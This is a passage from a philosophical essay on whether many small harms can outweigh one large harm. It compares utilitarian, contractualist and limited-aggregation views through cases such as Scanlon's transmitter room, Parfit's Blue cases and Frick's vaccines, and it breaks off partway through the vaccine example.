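The lottery answers the complaint in the tie-breaking argument well. Each additional swimmer raises the chance that the lifeguard will go to their rock, so nobody can say that she has ignored them. In 1998 Scanlon replied that if the lifeguard has already given full weight to Alan's life, deciding to save the two is not unfair to him, and there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". As Doggett explains the reply, Christine's danger is a reason to save her, not a reason to settle her fate by a particular procedure.

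Hirose objects that if there are a million people on the other rock, the lone swimmer's chance is so small that holding the lottery is deceptive. Reich answers that it is merely realistic. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe a case that seems worse for lotteries. A rescuer can save either a group of 500 people or any one of 500 separate pairs. Any lottery that gives all 1,500 people equal weight has a one in three chance of selecting the group of 500. Two times out of three, the rescuer saves two people and leaves 1,498. The expected number saved is 168, about a third of the 500 she could save.

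Scanlon's new argument also seems to count against the lottery. If the lifeguard goes straight to the five instead of drawing a name, the lone swimmer's chance falls from 1/6 to 0, and each of the five gains as much, from 5/6 to 1. If equal reasons counterbalance each other, one of these gains offsets his loss and four remain. A defender of lotteries can reply that losing one's only chance is worse than missing an equal gain for someone who will probably live anyway. That reply is serious when the lone swimmer's chance is one in six, but much weaker when it is about one in a million.

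## Can many small losses outweigh one large loss?

The swimmers on the rocks all stand to lose the same thing, but utilitarians and contractualists disagree far more sharply when each member of the larger group has very little to lose. The best-known case of this kind comes from Scanlon's 1998 book.

### Jones and the football match

Jones is working in the transmitter room of a television station when electrical equipment falls on his arm. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would require turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. If his colleagues wait until the match ends, his injury will not get worse, but he will be in severe pain for another hour. Should they free him now, and does the answer depend on how many people are watching?

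Suppose the hour of shocks costs Jones 10,000 units of well-being, and missing fifteen minutes of the match costs each viewer 1.

- The utilitarian compares 10,000 with the number of viewers. An audience of 10,001 is enough to make it right to leave Jones where he is. With a hundred million people watching, their total loss is ten thousand times his.
- The contractualist who uses pairwise comparison compares 10,000 with 1, however large the audience is. Jones can reasonably reject a principle that lets his colleagues wait.

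Different figures would change how many viewers it takes for their combined small losses to outweigh the one large loss on a utilitarian view, but some number would always be enough. A utilitarian might point out that the viewers would probably be horrified to learn what someone had suffered for their entertainment, but we can stipulate that they never find out.

Nearly everyone thinks Jones's colleagues should free him at once. Scanlon explained this in 1998 by arguing that the viewers' combined pleasures have "no justificatory weight", because no individual enjoys the total. Each viewer could tell Jones only that she would miss 15 minutes of football.

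### From one death to many headaches

Utilitarians can accept the verdict about Jones and argue that avoiding it requires giving up more than it seems to. In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) defends the even worse-sounding claim that some finite number of mild headaches would be worse than the death of an innocent person. If he is right, it is hard to see why viewers' enjoyment of football could never outweigh an hour of shocks.

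His argument is a chain of small steps. He leaves the numbers open, but with made-up ones it might go like this:

1. One death is less bad than a thousand mutilations.
2. A thousand mutilations are less bad than a million broken ankles.
3. A million broken ankles are less bad than a billion sprained ankles.
4. A billion sprained ankles are less bad than a trillion mild headaches.
5. So one death is less bad than a trillion mild headaches.

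If a step looks too big, we can add smaller steps in between or increase the number of people who bear the smaller loss. The conclusion also depends on "less bad than" being transitive, which means that if A is less bad than B and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons in the chain. She might say that no number of mutilations could be as bad as one death. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously would prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death. Rejecting a comparison between lesser harms is even less attractive, because it might imply that one sprained ankle is worse than billions of headaches.

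She might instead deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can send it down one of three tracks. On the first it will kill one person, on the second it will break the legs of a million people, and on the third it will give ten billion people a mild headache. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whatever the driver chooses, another choice would have been better, so he cannot act rightly.

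Norcross was writing for people who rank outcomes, and a contractualist can reply that she doesn't rank them. She asks what Jones could reject, and his objection may succeed even if the outcome in which he suffers is better overall. This answers Norcross's argument as stated, but its individual steps still pose a problem for her. Strict pairwise comparison requires us to spare one person a sprained ankle rather than spare any number of others a headache. Norcross calls the matching claim about outcomes "wildly implausible", and this claim about what we ought to do is no easier to believe.

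The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, based on a discussion by Parfit. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for one day less. The one person has the strongest complaint, though only by a day, so pairwise comparison favours sparing her and letting the million suffer. A contractualist could reply that the complaints are equal, since both fates are about as objectionable as possible, and then use the number of people to break the tie. The utilitarian answers that a day of agony is terrible no matter how many days came before it.

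Scanlon's 1998 exception for nearly equal burdens would deal with this example, but it makes Norcross's chain harder for the contractualist to answer. If the steps are small enough, she now accepts that numbers count at every step, while denying that any number of headaches could justify letting someone die. She needs to explain when losses are close enough to add up, and why adding them up at each step doesn't commit her to weighing headaches against a death.

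Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar conclusion in two steps. He says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, since we would expect that risk to kill five of them. It is also better for the five million to run this risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. He concludes that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

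The second premise is attractive when we think about each person's prospects, since people routinely take small risks with their lives for modest benefits. The first is attractive when we think about how many people will die. A contractualist who judges complaints by prospects can reject the first premise if we know who the one person is, because certain death gives someone a far stronger complaint than a one in a million risk does. If she judges complaints by what actually happens to people, she can reject the second, because at least one of the five million will almost certainly die, and death grounds a far stronger complaint than a headache. Norcross's argument works against her only if she switches between the two ways of judging.

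### Lives for convenience

Norcross also argues that most of us already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would inconvenience drivers but would very probably save many lives each year. Most people don't think the country is obliged to introduce one. Those who think it is can consider whether it must also lower the limit to 40 or 30, or abolish private cars.

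Norcross considers eight differences between the fast-driving case and the headache case, and argues that none justifies opposite verdicts. One is that we cannot identify the victims of fast driving. He imagines that an accident has killed almost everyone in New York, and that the governor wants the few survivors dead. He argues that bombing the city without finding out who they are would be no better than bombing it after listing their names.

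Another suggestion is that drivers accept the risk and benefit from the system. But some victims are small children, who had no say in how they travelled, and others never use cars and die from the pollution.

Norcross's original example involved killing someone to stop the headaches, whereas a government that leaves the speed limit high arguably only lets people die. He changes the example to test whether this difference matters. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of one-hour headaches in a neighbouring town. On his way to the station he sees a baby drowning in a pond. He could easily rescue her, but he would miss his train, and no later one would arrive before the headaches begin. If he hurries on, he doesn't kill the baby, but few people would find that any more acceptable. This is a good test because it removes the killing from the headache example, and our judgement stays the same.

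Our reluctance to add up headaches seems strong, so the speed limit may be the exception. If a very low limit added half an hour a day to someone's travel for fifty years, she would lose 9,125 hours, which is more than a year. She might also have to give up a job that is too far away, or fail to reach a hospital in time. Each person's objection to a very low limit is therefore much stronger than an objection to a headache.

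This only partly helps the contractualist. A child who dies on the road loses decades of life, and if complaints depend on what actually happens to people, the child still has the strongest one. To defend ordinary speed limits, the contractualist probably has to consider people's prospects as well, or admit that the number of people affected matters.

### A million turns

Some people would add up harms like broken ankles but think very small benefits are too trivial to count. They might say we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objects that if we always chose this way, everyone could end up worse off.

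*Aggregating the Right Moments* (2017), a blog post, gives the version with the simplest arithmetic. A community has a million members. In each of a million rounds, we can give either one member an extra year or every member an extra minute. Each member is the candidate for the year exactly once. A year contains 365 × 24 × 60 = 525,600 minutes.

| Policy | Result of one round | Each member's gain after a million rounds |
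|---|---|---|
| Always choose the year | 525,600 minutes for one member | 525,600 minutes, or 1 year |
| Always choose the minutes | 1 minute for every member | 1,000,000 minutes, or about 1.9 years |

If we always choose the year, every member loses about eleven months of life. The same calculation applies if we are sparing people a year or a minute of pain. Parfit concludes that the claim about trivial benefits, though plausible, is false.

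A contractualist can agree that the policy is bad without adding anything up across people. Every member has a complaint against a principle that always favours the year, and nobody has a complaint against the alternative. The small effects accumulate within one life, as they do with pollution, and Scanlon calls adding them up in this way intrapersonal aggregation.

The disagreement is then about a choice that we face only once. Parfit's supporters argue that the million choices are all alike, so if it is wrong to make all of them, it is wrong to make any one of them. This does not follow in general, since taking fifty painkillers in an hour may kill you even though taking one would help. Parfit's supporters can reply that the pills interact in the body, whereas an extra year is worth as much to one member whether or not the others get one.

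That seems right about the value of the year, but the members' complaints do depend on the number of rounds. A member who misses the year gets one minute in return if there is a single round, but 1.9 years if there are a million. She has a strong objection to losing the year in the first case and none in the second. So the argument from repetition refutes a principle of always choosing the year, but a contractualist can still favour the year when the choice is rare.

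Jones's case works the same way. Suppose a million viewers each had one such accident during their lives, and the station always cut the broadcast. Each viewer would miss fifteen million minutes of television, or more than 28 years, to avoid one hour of shocks. Anyone would have good reason to reject that principle. But real accidents of this kind are extremely rare, so under a principle of freeing people at once, each viewer would miss perhaps fifteen minutes in a lifetime. What Jones's colleagues owe him therefore depends on how often other people have accidents, which a utilitarian may find odd. Many duties to help seem to work like this. For example, a driver should stop for a stranded motorist on an empty road but could hardly stop for one every mile.

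### Having more to lose and being worse off

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit calls conclusions like the utilitarian verdict on Jones unacceptable, but he thinks Scanlon misdiagnosed the utilitarians' mistake. In Parfit's view, they are right to count numbers, and their mistake is to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed. He supports this with matched cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from *On What Matters* (2011). Each sets a woman called Blue against some number of other people.

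| Case | What the figures show | If we do nothing | If we choose Blue's large benefit | If we choose the small benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Days of pain | Blue 100, others 10 | Blue 0, others 10 | Blue 100, others 0 |
| Four | Days of pain | Everyone 100 | Blue 0, others 100 | Everyone 90 |
| Six | Age at death | Everyone 30 | Blue 70, others 30 | Everyone 35 |

In Case Three, the utilitarian treats the others as soon as there are more than ten of them. Pairwise comparison favours Blue, whose complaint is 100 against 10 for each of the others. Parfit thinks most of us would also favour Blue, perhaps against any number of the others. So far, this supports Scanlon's restriction. But Blue differs from the others in two ways. She has more to lose, and she would be much worse off than they are if we didn't treat her.

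Case Four removes the second difference by starting everyone with 100 days of pain. We can either relieve Blue of all her pain or relieve everyone, including Blue, of 10 days. Blue would lose 90 pain-free days if we chose the second option, and each of the others would lose 10 if we chose the first. By pairwise comparison, we should therefore still relieve Blue of all her pain, even if this leaves a million others with 100 days each. Parfit thinks this is clearly false. Case Six has the same structure with years of life. Either Blue lives to 70 and everyone else dies at 30, or everyone lives to 35. Blue's complaint is 35 years and each other person's is 5, but it seems wrong to give Blue her long life while a million others die at 30.

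Blue has far more to lose than anyone else in all three cases, but we favour her only when she would also be far worse off. Parfit concludes that her being worse off explains our judgement in Case Three, and that the ban on adding gets the right answer there by coincidence. He recommends priority for the worse off, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Equality or Priority?*, he distinguishes this view from the aim of making people equal. In the contractualist form of the view, people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are.

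Everyone in Case Four and Case Six starts out equally badly off, so giving priority to the worse off does not settle either case. The small benefits win only if we add them up. Parfit therefore wants contractualists to drop the individualist restriction as well, so that people can object on behalf of a group.

The result would not be utilitarianism. In a version of Case Six with a patient named Jack, Parfit thinks it would be better to give Jack and six others five years each than to give Jack alone forty, although this provides only 35 years in total. If Jack would die at 30 and the others at 70, Parfit finds it fairly plausible to give Jack forty years rather than give twenty others five years each, although the others would gain 100 years in total.

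These cases are good evidence against a strict ban on adding losses across people, but weaker evidence that giving priority to the worse off explains what we think about Jones. Suppose his loss is 10,000 times as large as each viewer's, and we count it a hundred times over because his pain makes him so badly off. It then weighs as much as the losses of 1,000,000 viewers, so an audience of 1,000,001 outweighs it. Giving his loss more weight would only raise the number of viewers required. So anyone who thinks that no number of viewers could justify leaving Jones in pain needs something besides priority to explain why.

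Now suppose Jones is rich, healthy and happy, and the viewers are lonely hospital patients for whom the match is their only pleasure that month. If priority depends on how people's whole lives go, it now favours the patients, but it still seems wrong to leave Jones in pain. A supporter of priority could instead consider only how people fare during the hour of the match. That would make Jones the worst off again, but the losses of a large enough audience would still outweigh his pain.

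Contractualists can answer Parfit by accepting the verdicts he finds absurd, on the grounds that the restriction is essential to their theory. They can also point out that such cases are uncommon, as Parfit concedes, because doctors can often give equal benefits to everyone who is equally badly off.

Another answer uses Scanlon's early view that the strength of a person's complaint depends partly on how badly off they would be in absolute terms. In Case Six, the others would die at 30 if we favoured Blue, whereas Blue would live to at least 35 under either treatment, so each of their complaints may be stronger than hers. But pairwise comparison must give the same answer whether there is one other person or a million. If one person's five years outweigh Blue's thirty-five, Blue must give up thirty-five years even when only one other person would benefit. It is more plausible that the number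 of others matters.

### Scanlon's new analysis

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon agrees that it was a mistake to deal with Jones's case by barring all aggregation. He is also inclined to accept Parfit's point that a person's reason to want help may be stronger the worse off they would be without it. He now asks when many lesser reasons can counterbalance a weightier one, as equal reasons do in the rocks case.

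He has no general answer, and a simple one would bring him very close to utilitarianism. Suppose that in Case Six we measure reasons only by years of life, so that seven losses of five years offset Blue's loss of thirty-five. If there are eight other people, any one of them could point out that the other seven offset Blue's reason and nothing is left to oppose her own. She could then reject a principle that favoured Blue. Eight is also the smallest number at which the small benefits have the greater total, 45 years against 40. By the same method, 10,001 viewers could be enough to justify leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

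Scanlon avoids this by denying that every benefit counts in every decision. In his view, reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, an idea he credits to Kamm, so they do not form what the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "a mathematical whole". Scanlon thinks relevance depends on how the people involved are related and what is being decided, as well as on how much each person stands to gain or lose.

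Scanlon therefore looks again at the relation between the viewers and the television company. The company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match. They may have planned their evening around it, and cable subscribers may have paid for it. So a viewer can appeal to what the company owes her as well as to her enjoyment. Scanlon compares this to a promise that you could keep only by leaving someone else in serious need. He thinks Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers. The company is then no longer obliged to show the match without a break, so there are no obligations of this kind to add up. Scanlon borrows a phrase from the philosopher Victor Tadros to say that Jones's pain disables the viewers' reasons rather than outweighing them.

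This explains why the size of the audience can matter in one decision and not in another. When engineers need to shut down the transmitter for routine maintenance, they should do it when few people are watching. The company still has obligations to its viewers during maintenance, so their reasons still count and add up.

Scanlon then supposes that the viewers are strangers to whom nobody has promised anything, so they can appeal only to their enjoyment. He argues that since the stronger reason, based on an assurance, did not count against freeing Jones, this weaker one cannot either. A utilitarian could try to exclude the viewers' pleasure as well, but Scanlon sees nothing in the aim of maximizing happiness that would explain why some happiness should not count.

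The doubtful step is the one from a single viewer to all of them. Jones's pain is obviously a good enough reason to disappoint one viewer, but the utilitarian was asking whether it is a good enough reason to disappoint a hundred million. An obligation that would lapse if it were the only one doesn't necessarily lapse when there are many others like it. Suppose a bus driver could take a passenger with a broken finger straight to hospital, but the detour would make another passenger miss a job interview. Perhaps he should make the detour. If forty passengers would miss interviews, it is much less clear that he should, although he has the same relation to each of them and each would lose the same thing.

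Scanlon admits that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question". He doesn't think this makes his theory circular as long as contractualists can settle such questions by their own method, but he accepts that it makes the theory less able to explain right and wrong in terms of people's reasons. The bus case suggests that the relation between the parties can't alone determine which losses are relevant. The forty interviews seem to count because missing one is a serious loss compared with an untreated broken finger, while missing fifteen minutes of football is a tiny loss compared with an hour of electric shocks.

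## Can numbers count only when losses are close in size?

Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, asks whether there is any number of people you should save from paralysis rather than save one person from death, and then asks the same about migraines. Many people answer yes for paralysis and no for migraines. Neither utilitarianism nor strict pairwise comparison allows both answers.

Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is an attempt to keep both judgements. It allows weaker claims to be added up only if they are close enough in strength to the claims they compete with, where a claim is one person's call on the agent for help. A weaker claim that is close enough is said to be relevant to the stronger one. One claim can be relevant to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being relevant to the third. A supporter can therefore add up losses at every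 step of Norcross's argument without ever weighing headaches against a life.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed the version that most critics discuss. He calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims, and it has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
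3. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The agent should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from severe harm 10.1, and a claim to be saved from mild harm 2. A claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim it competes with.

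- **One death against ten severe harms.** Since 10.1 is more than a tenth of 100, the severe harms count. They win by 101 to 100.
- **Ten severe harms against sixty mild ones.** Since 2 is more than a tenth of 10.1, the mild harms count. They win by 120 to 101.
- **One death against any number of mild harms.** Since 2 is less than a tenth of 100, the mild harms do not count, and the death wins by 100 to 0.

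The figure of a tenth is made up. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve tests relevance by what a person may refuse to sacrifice. Suppose you could use your medicine either to prevent your own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Giving it to the stranger would be admirable, but you may keep it. You may not keep it just to avoid a headache. By this test, paraplegia is relevant to death, but a headache is not. If you imagine yourself in the place of each headache sufferer in turn, each ought to give way to the dying person, so no conflict remains to be settled by counting.

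Kamm also thinks that small losses cannot add up to outweigh a life, but she extends this to some large losses too. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve reports her view that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death. He finds it absurd that a health service would have to save the one person rather than prevent the paraplegia.

Zhang objects to Voorhoeve's test with a case in which many people have each solemnly promised Bea to save her life if it is ever in danger, even if they lose both arms by doing so. None of them may now save their own arms instead of her life. But a third party who has to choose between saving Bea's life and saving the arms of thousands of them surely shouldn't ignore the arms. Voorhoeve can reply that the test is meant only for people who aren't bound by a promise or special relationship. That seems a fair repair,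 though the test then depends on how large a loss is rather than on what these particular people may refuse.

Any sharp threshold also gives awkward results near the cutoff. If the severe harm had a strength of 9.9 instead of 10.1, a billion cases of it would count for nothing against one death. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight might instead fall gradually to zero as the gap between it and the competing claim widens.

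### Three options at once

Suppose a doctor can save one patient from death, ten from a severe harm or sixty from a mild one. Saving the ten beats saving the one, saving the sixty beats saving the ten, and saving the one beats saving the sixty. Whichever option she chooses, another beats it in a direct comparison.

Voorhoeve avoids the cycle with a global test of relevance, which compares each claim with the strongest competing claim under any available option. Because a death is at stake, the mild harms don't count and the doctor should treat the ten. But if the dying patient can't be saved, the mild harms count again and she should treat the sixty. Parfit, Norcross and others think this is a decisive objection. The doctor would have reason to find out whether she could save a patient she won't save either way, and she would be respecting that patient by helping ten other people.

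Voorhoeve replies that promises can work in the same way. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker. This would be generous but is not a duty, and you decide to go on living alone. Then a friend whom you once promised to put up asks to stay. You may not refuse him for the sake of your privacy, but you may refuse him in order to take in the asylum seeker, and you decide to do that. His request has changed what you may do although he never gets the room, and it would have been worth searching your email for it. The example does show that an option nobody takes can rule out another. One difference is that only you lose something because of the friend's request, whereas sixty other people lose their treatment because of the dying patient's presence.

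*Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) presents a case that is harder for Voorhoeve. With the present figures, the doctor can prevent one death (100), twelve severe harms (121.2), or eleven severe harms (111.1) together with a million mild ones. The third option beats the first on its severe harms alone, and it beats the second because a million mild harms far outweigh one severe harm. Yet under global relevance, the dying patient's claim stops the mild harms from counting, so the doctor should treat the twelve. A million people then go without help because of a claim that the eleven severe harms already outweigh.

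Mann concludes that a claim supports an option only relative to one particular alternative. She thinks the doctor should choose an option that no other option beats, if there is one. If the options beat one another in a cycle, the doctor should look at each option's worst defeat and add up the claims that still count against the option that beats it.

| Option | Loses to | What still counts in its favour |
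|---|---|---|
| Prevent one death | Ten severe harms | 100 |
| Prevent ten severe harms | Sixty mild harms | 101 |
| Prevent sixty mild harms | One death | 0 |

So the doctor should treat the ten, as Voorhoeve says, but in Mann's own case she should help the eleven and the million. For Mann, the right choice still depends on what other options are available, since without the dying patient the doctor should still treat the sixty.

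Campbell Brown would permit every option in the cycle, because each beats one alternative and loses to another. His view satisfies an attractive consistency condition, that if an option is permissible, so is any available option that is at least as good in a direct comparison. But it also permits the doctor to treat the sixty mild harms and let the patient die. As Mann points out, this seems just as wrong as it does when the only other option is to save the patient.

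### One more against a billion more

Even a choice between two options can cause trouble if people in the same group have different claims. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) starts with a choice like the one between one death and ten severe harms, which the ten win by 101 to 100. It then adds one person facing a mild harm to the dying patient's side and a billion to the other.

- On the dying patient's side, the mild claim competes with claims of 10.1, so it counts. The total is 100 + 2 = 102.
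- On the other side, the mild claims compete with a claim of 100, so none of the billion counts. The total is still 101.

When one side gains one claim and the other gains a billion, the verdict switches to the side that gained one. Respect for the dying patient can't explain this switch, because saving the ten instead of him was not disrespectful before the others arrived.

Clause 4 can also be read as measuring every claim against the strongest claim on either side. Tomlin calls this anchoring by strength, and the earlier reading anchoring by competition. Under anchoring by strength, all the mild claims drop out together and the ten win again. But suppose a lifeboat crew passes over ten people facing severe harms to reach sixty facing mild ones, then learns that someone among the sixty is dying. The mild claims now drop out, leaving 100 against 101, so the crew must turn back to the ten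 because the discovery of a dying person has weakened the case for saving the sixty.

Tomlin tries two other ways of anchoring, with similar results. He fears that no such rule can both give equal claims equal weight and ensure that adding a person to a group never counts against saving that group.

### The sore throat

Victor Tadros suggests a solution in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019). He treats relevance as local, meaning that it holds between particular claims. On his view, a mild harm cannot count against a death, but it can counterbalance other reasons for saving the group that includes the dying person. In *Relevance Rides Again?* (2020), Aart van Gils and Tomlin turn this idea into a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching. You start with the strongest claim and look for competing claims relevant to it. If they are enough to offset it, you remove it along with them,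 then repeat the process with the strongest remaining claim.

In the case of the billion, the ten severe harms offset the death, one mild harm offsets another, and the rest of the billion settle the case in favor of their side. In the lifeboat case, the death and the ten severe harms also offset each other, and the crew keeps heading for the sixty. Both verdicts seem right.

Kamm describes a case that counts against local relevance. You can save either Hugo's life, or Iris's life and also cure Jim's sore throat. Under local relevance, the two deaths offset each other and the sore throat remains, so you must save Iris. Kamm thinks a sore throat should not decide who lives. Under global relevance, the sore throat doesn't count, so you may save either person or toss a coin. Brown, van Gils and Tomlin doubt that we should keep Kamm's judgement. They have a point, because once the lives offset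 each other, the sore throat isn't being weighed against a life. But without the coin toss, Hugo would lose an even chance of survival, which is worth far more to him than the cure is to Jim.

Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* combines the two kinds of relevance by matching claims locally and adding a veto. If counting a kind of claim that is irrelevant to yours would prevent your rescue, you can insist that nobody count it. Hugo can therefore veto the sore throat. The dying person in the lifeboat case has no reason to veto the mild claims, because counting them favors saving her.

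The veto also has the odd effect that adding the same claim to both sides can reverse the verdict. Suppose one more dying person joins each side in the lifeboat case. The one who joins the ten can veto the mild claims, and his side then wins by 201 to 200. Steuwer accepts this reversal because saving the sixty would now mean letting someone die to prevent mild harms.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. In a version with the figures used here, we can help either Group A, who face one death and eleven severe harms, or Group B, who face ten severe harms and sixty mild ones. We can split this choice into smaller ones in two ways.

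| Split | From Group A | From Group B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 death (100) | 60 mild (irrelevant) | A |
| First | 11 severe (111.1) | 10 severe (101) | A |
| Second | 1 death (100) | 10 severe (101) | B |
| Second | 11 severe (111.1) | 60 mild (120) | B |

Anyone who saves Group B must accept that A won its contest with the sixty, gained more than B did, and then lost. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, calls this the first horn. Anyone who saves Group A faces the second horn, because two losing groups have combined to beat two winning ones.

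Steuwer notes that supporters of limited aggregation must accept all four small verdicts, so they cannot also hold that an option that wins in every part always wins in the whole. The two theories that limited aggregation tries to improve on, utilitarianism and strict pairwise comparison, can both hold this principle. For a utilitarian, the sixty mild harms outweigh the death by 120 to 100, so the first split no longer favours A in every part. Under strict pairwise comparison, whoever has the strongest claim wins in the parts and in the whole.

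Steuwer would save Group A, because the dying patient can veto the mild harms. He argues that grouping people can change what we can say to each of them. When we save ten people from severe harms, we can give the dying patient a justification that we could not give if we were saving only the sixty.

### Zhang's individualist account

Voorhoeve presents his principle as a compromise between adding claims and comparing them one by one. Zhang wants to derive limited aggregation from the personal reasons of single individuals, so that a contractualist can accept it without borrowing from utilitarianism.

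Zhang begins with the idea, which Scanlon applied to the football viewers, that a reason can be disabled and not just outweighed. Suppose you need $900 for a rare stamp and will inherit money when your uncle dies. According to Zhang, the stamp gives you no reason to hasten his death, because the value of a life makes a stamp collection the wrong sort of thing to weigh against it. He thinks the same is true of a headache. If preventing one headache gives us no reason to let someone die, preventing a billion gives us none either. But he thinks paraplegia is serious enough that preventing it remains a reason.

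Zhang then extends his argument from equal consideration to unequal losses. He argues that what we are willing to give up for each person should be in proportion to what that person has at stake. Suppose a person facing death has a claim of 100, and each of n people facing severe harm has a claim of 10.1. A rescuer who saves the one person gives up 10.1n to meet a claim of 100. She should then be willing to give up 10.1% as much, or about 1.02n, to meet a claim of 10.1. She could have saved any one of the n, along with the others, by giving up only the one life, or 100. Each of the n can therefore complain once 1.02n is more than 100.

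If we take "in proportion" this literally, the complaint requires 99 people, although ten are enough for the larger sum. Zhang gives no exact rate of exchange, but the gap matters because an argument that starts from individual complaints can support counting people without supporting the sum in Voorhoeve's clause 5.

For mixed groups, Zhang proposes the Partial Primacy Account. You start with the strongest claims, find the competing claims relevant to them, then the claims relevant to those, and so on. You set aside any claim this search doesn't reach and offset the rest, starting with the weakest. If we still assume that ten severe harms outweigh a death, the rules compare as follows.

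| Rule | One more against a billion more | Lifeboat | Sore throat | Horton's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring by competition | Side with one more | Sixty and the dying person | Either | Group A |
| Anchoring by strength | Side with a billion more | Ten severe | Either | Group A |
| Sequential Claims-Matching | Side with a billion more | Sixty and the dying person | Iris and Jim | Group B |
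| Steuwer | Side with a billion more | Sixty and the dying person | Either | Group A |
| Zhang | Side with a billion more | Sixty and the dying person | Either | Group B |

In Horton's case, Zhang says that the sixty mild harms bear on the choice only because of the eleven severe harms in Group A. When those are present, each of the sixty people can fairly ask us to weigh her mild harm against them. But the dying patient can reply that her group would win easily if nobody counted the mild harms, so she dies because of them. Zhang accepts this here, yet he would let you save Hugo no matter how many sore throats you could cure along with saving Iris. Steuwer's veto is more faithful to the idea that made limited aggregation attractive, that nobody should die to spare others trivial harms.

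### Does the menu matter?

If a view makes a doctor's choice between two groups depend on whether she could have saved a third, that may not be enough reason to reject it, since Tomlin shows that utilitarians can face similar cycles. Suppose you are giving a prize to Ana, Boris or Chloe. Onlookers would be happiest if Ana won and least happy if Chloe did, but Chloe would be so miserable about losing specifically to Ana that her misery would outweigh their preference. A utilitarian would then choose Ana over Boris, Boris over Chloe, and Chloe over Ana. Utilitarians can say that "choosing Ana and upsetting Chloe" is a different option from choosing Ana over Boris, but supporters of limited aggregation can redescribe their options too.

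Contractualists have a further reason to expect this kind of dependence, because whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on the alternatives. If the doctor treats the sixty when she could have saved the dying patient, the patient has a complaint that he would not have had if he were beyond help. The verdict changes because of that complaint, so in this case the change results from competing claims and is not a defect.

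The same defence fails where nobody's complaint explains why the verdict changes. In the cases of the billion and the lifeboat, no option is added or removed, and the new verdict is no easier to justify to anyone who loses by it. These defects belong to the two anchoring rules, and the later proposals avoid them. Mann's case of the eleven and the million counts against global relevance for a similar reason. The severe harms already outweigh the dying patient's claim, so ignoring the mild ones does not help him.

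Choices made in stages are harder. Suppose the doctor first passes over the dying patient to help the ten, then passes over the ten to help the sixty. Each step follows from a direct comparison, but she ends up preventing mild harms when she could have saved a life. Horton has raised such objections using risky choices, and Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that they also arise without risk. Wu blames the principles about choice over time that the objections rely on. In this example, the doctor can avoid the result by remembering whom she has passed over. She passed over the dying patient to help ten people facing severe harms, and if she then abandons them for the sixty, she still owes him a justification.

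## What happens when nobody knows who will be harmed?

Unlike Jones's colleagues, who know whom they would be leaving in pain, a government that opens a new road knows only that the traffic will eventually kill somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man out walking his dog when a blameless driver hits and kills him. Cars had improved his life in many ways, but not enough to make up for his early death. Could he reasonably reject a principle that permits driving?

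Ex ante contractualists measure the victim's complaint by his prospects before anyone knew what would happen. They multiply the value of each possible outcome for him by its probability and add up the results, which contractualism allows because the adding is within one life. A tiny risk of death gives him a tiny complaint, and the benefits of driving easily outweigh it. Ex post contractualists measure his complaint by what actually happens to him, however unlikely it was. He has lost his life, and other people's complaints about having to take the train are trivial by comparison.

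Utilitarians don't have to choose between these measures. Suppose, to use Fried's figures, that a new flu vaccine will kill about one in a million recipients, and ten million people get it. A utilitarian reaches the same total whether she adds up the ten million small risks or counts the ten expected deaths. A contractualist who looks at one person at a time finds either a one in a million risk or a death, depending on the measure.

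### Three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in 2015 with a pair of vaccine choices. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) combines them into one case. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines, here called Limp, Chance and Gene.

- **Limp** saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- **Chance** gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The children's outcomes are independent of one another.
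- **Gene** lets 999,000 children survive unharmed, but it is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

Rüger sets full health at 10, life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The expected totals are:

- Limp: 1,000,000 × 8 = 8,000,000.
- Chance: 1,000,000 × 0.999 × 10 = 9,990,000.
- Gene: 999,000 × 10 = 9,990,000.

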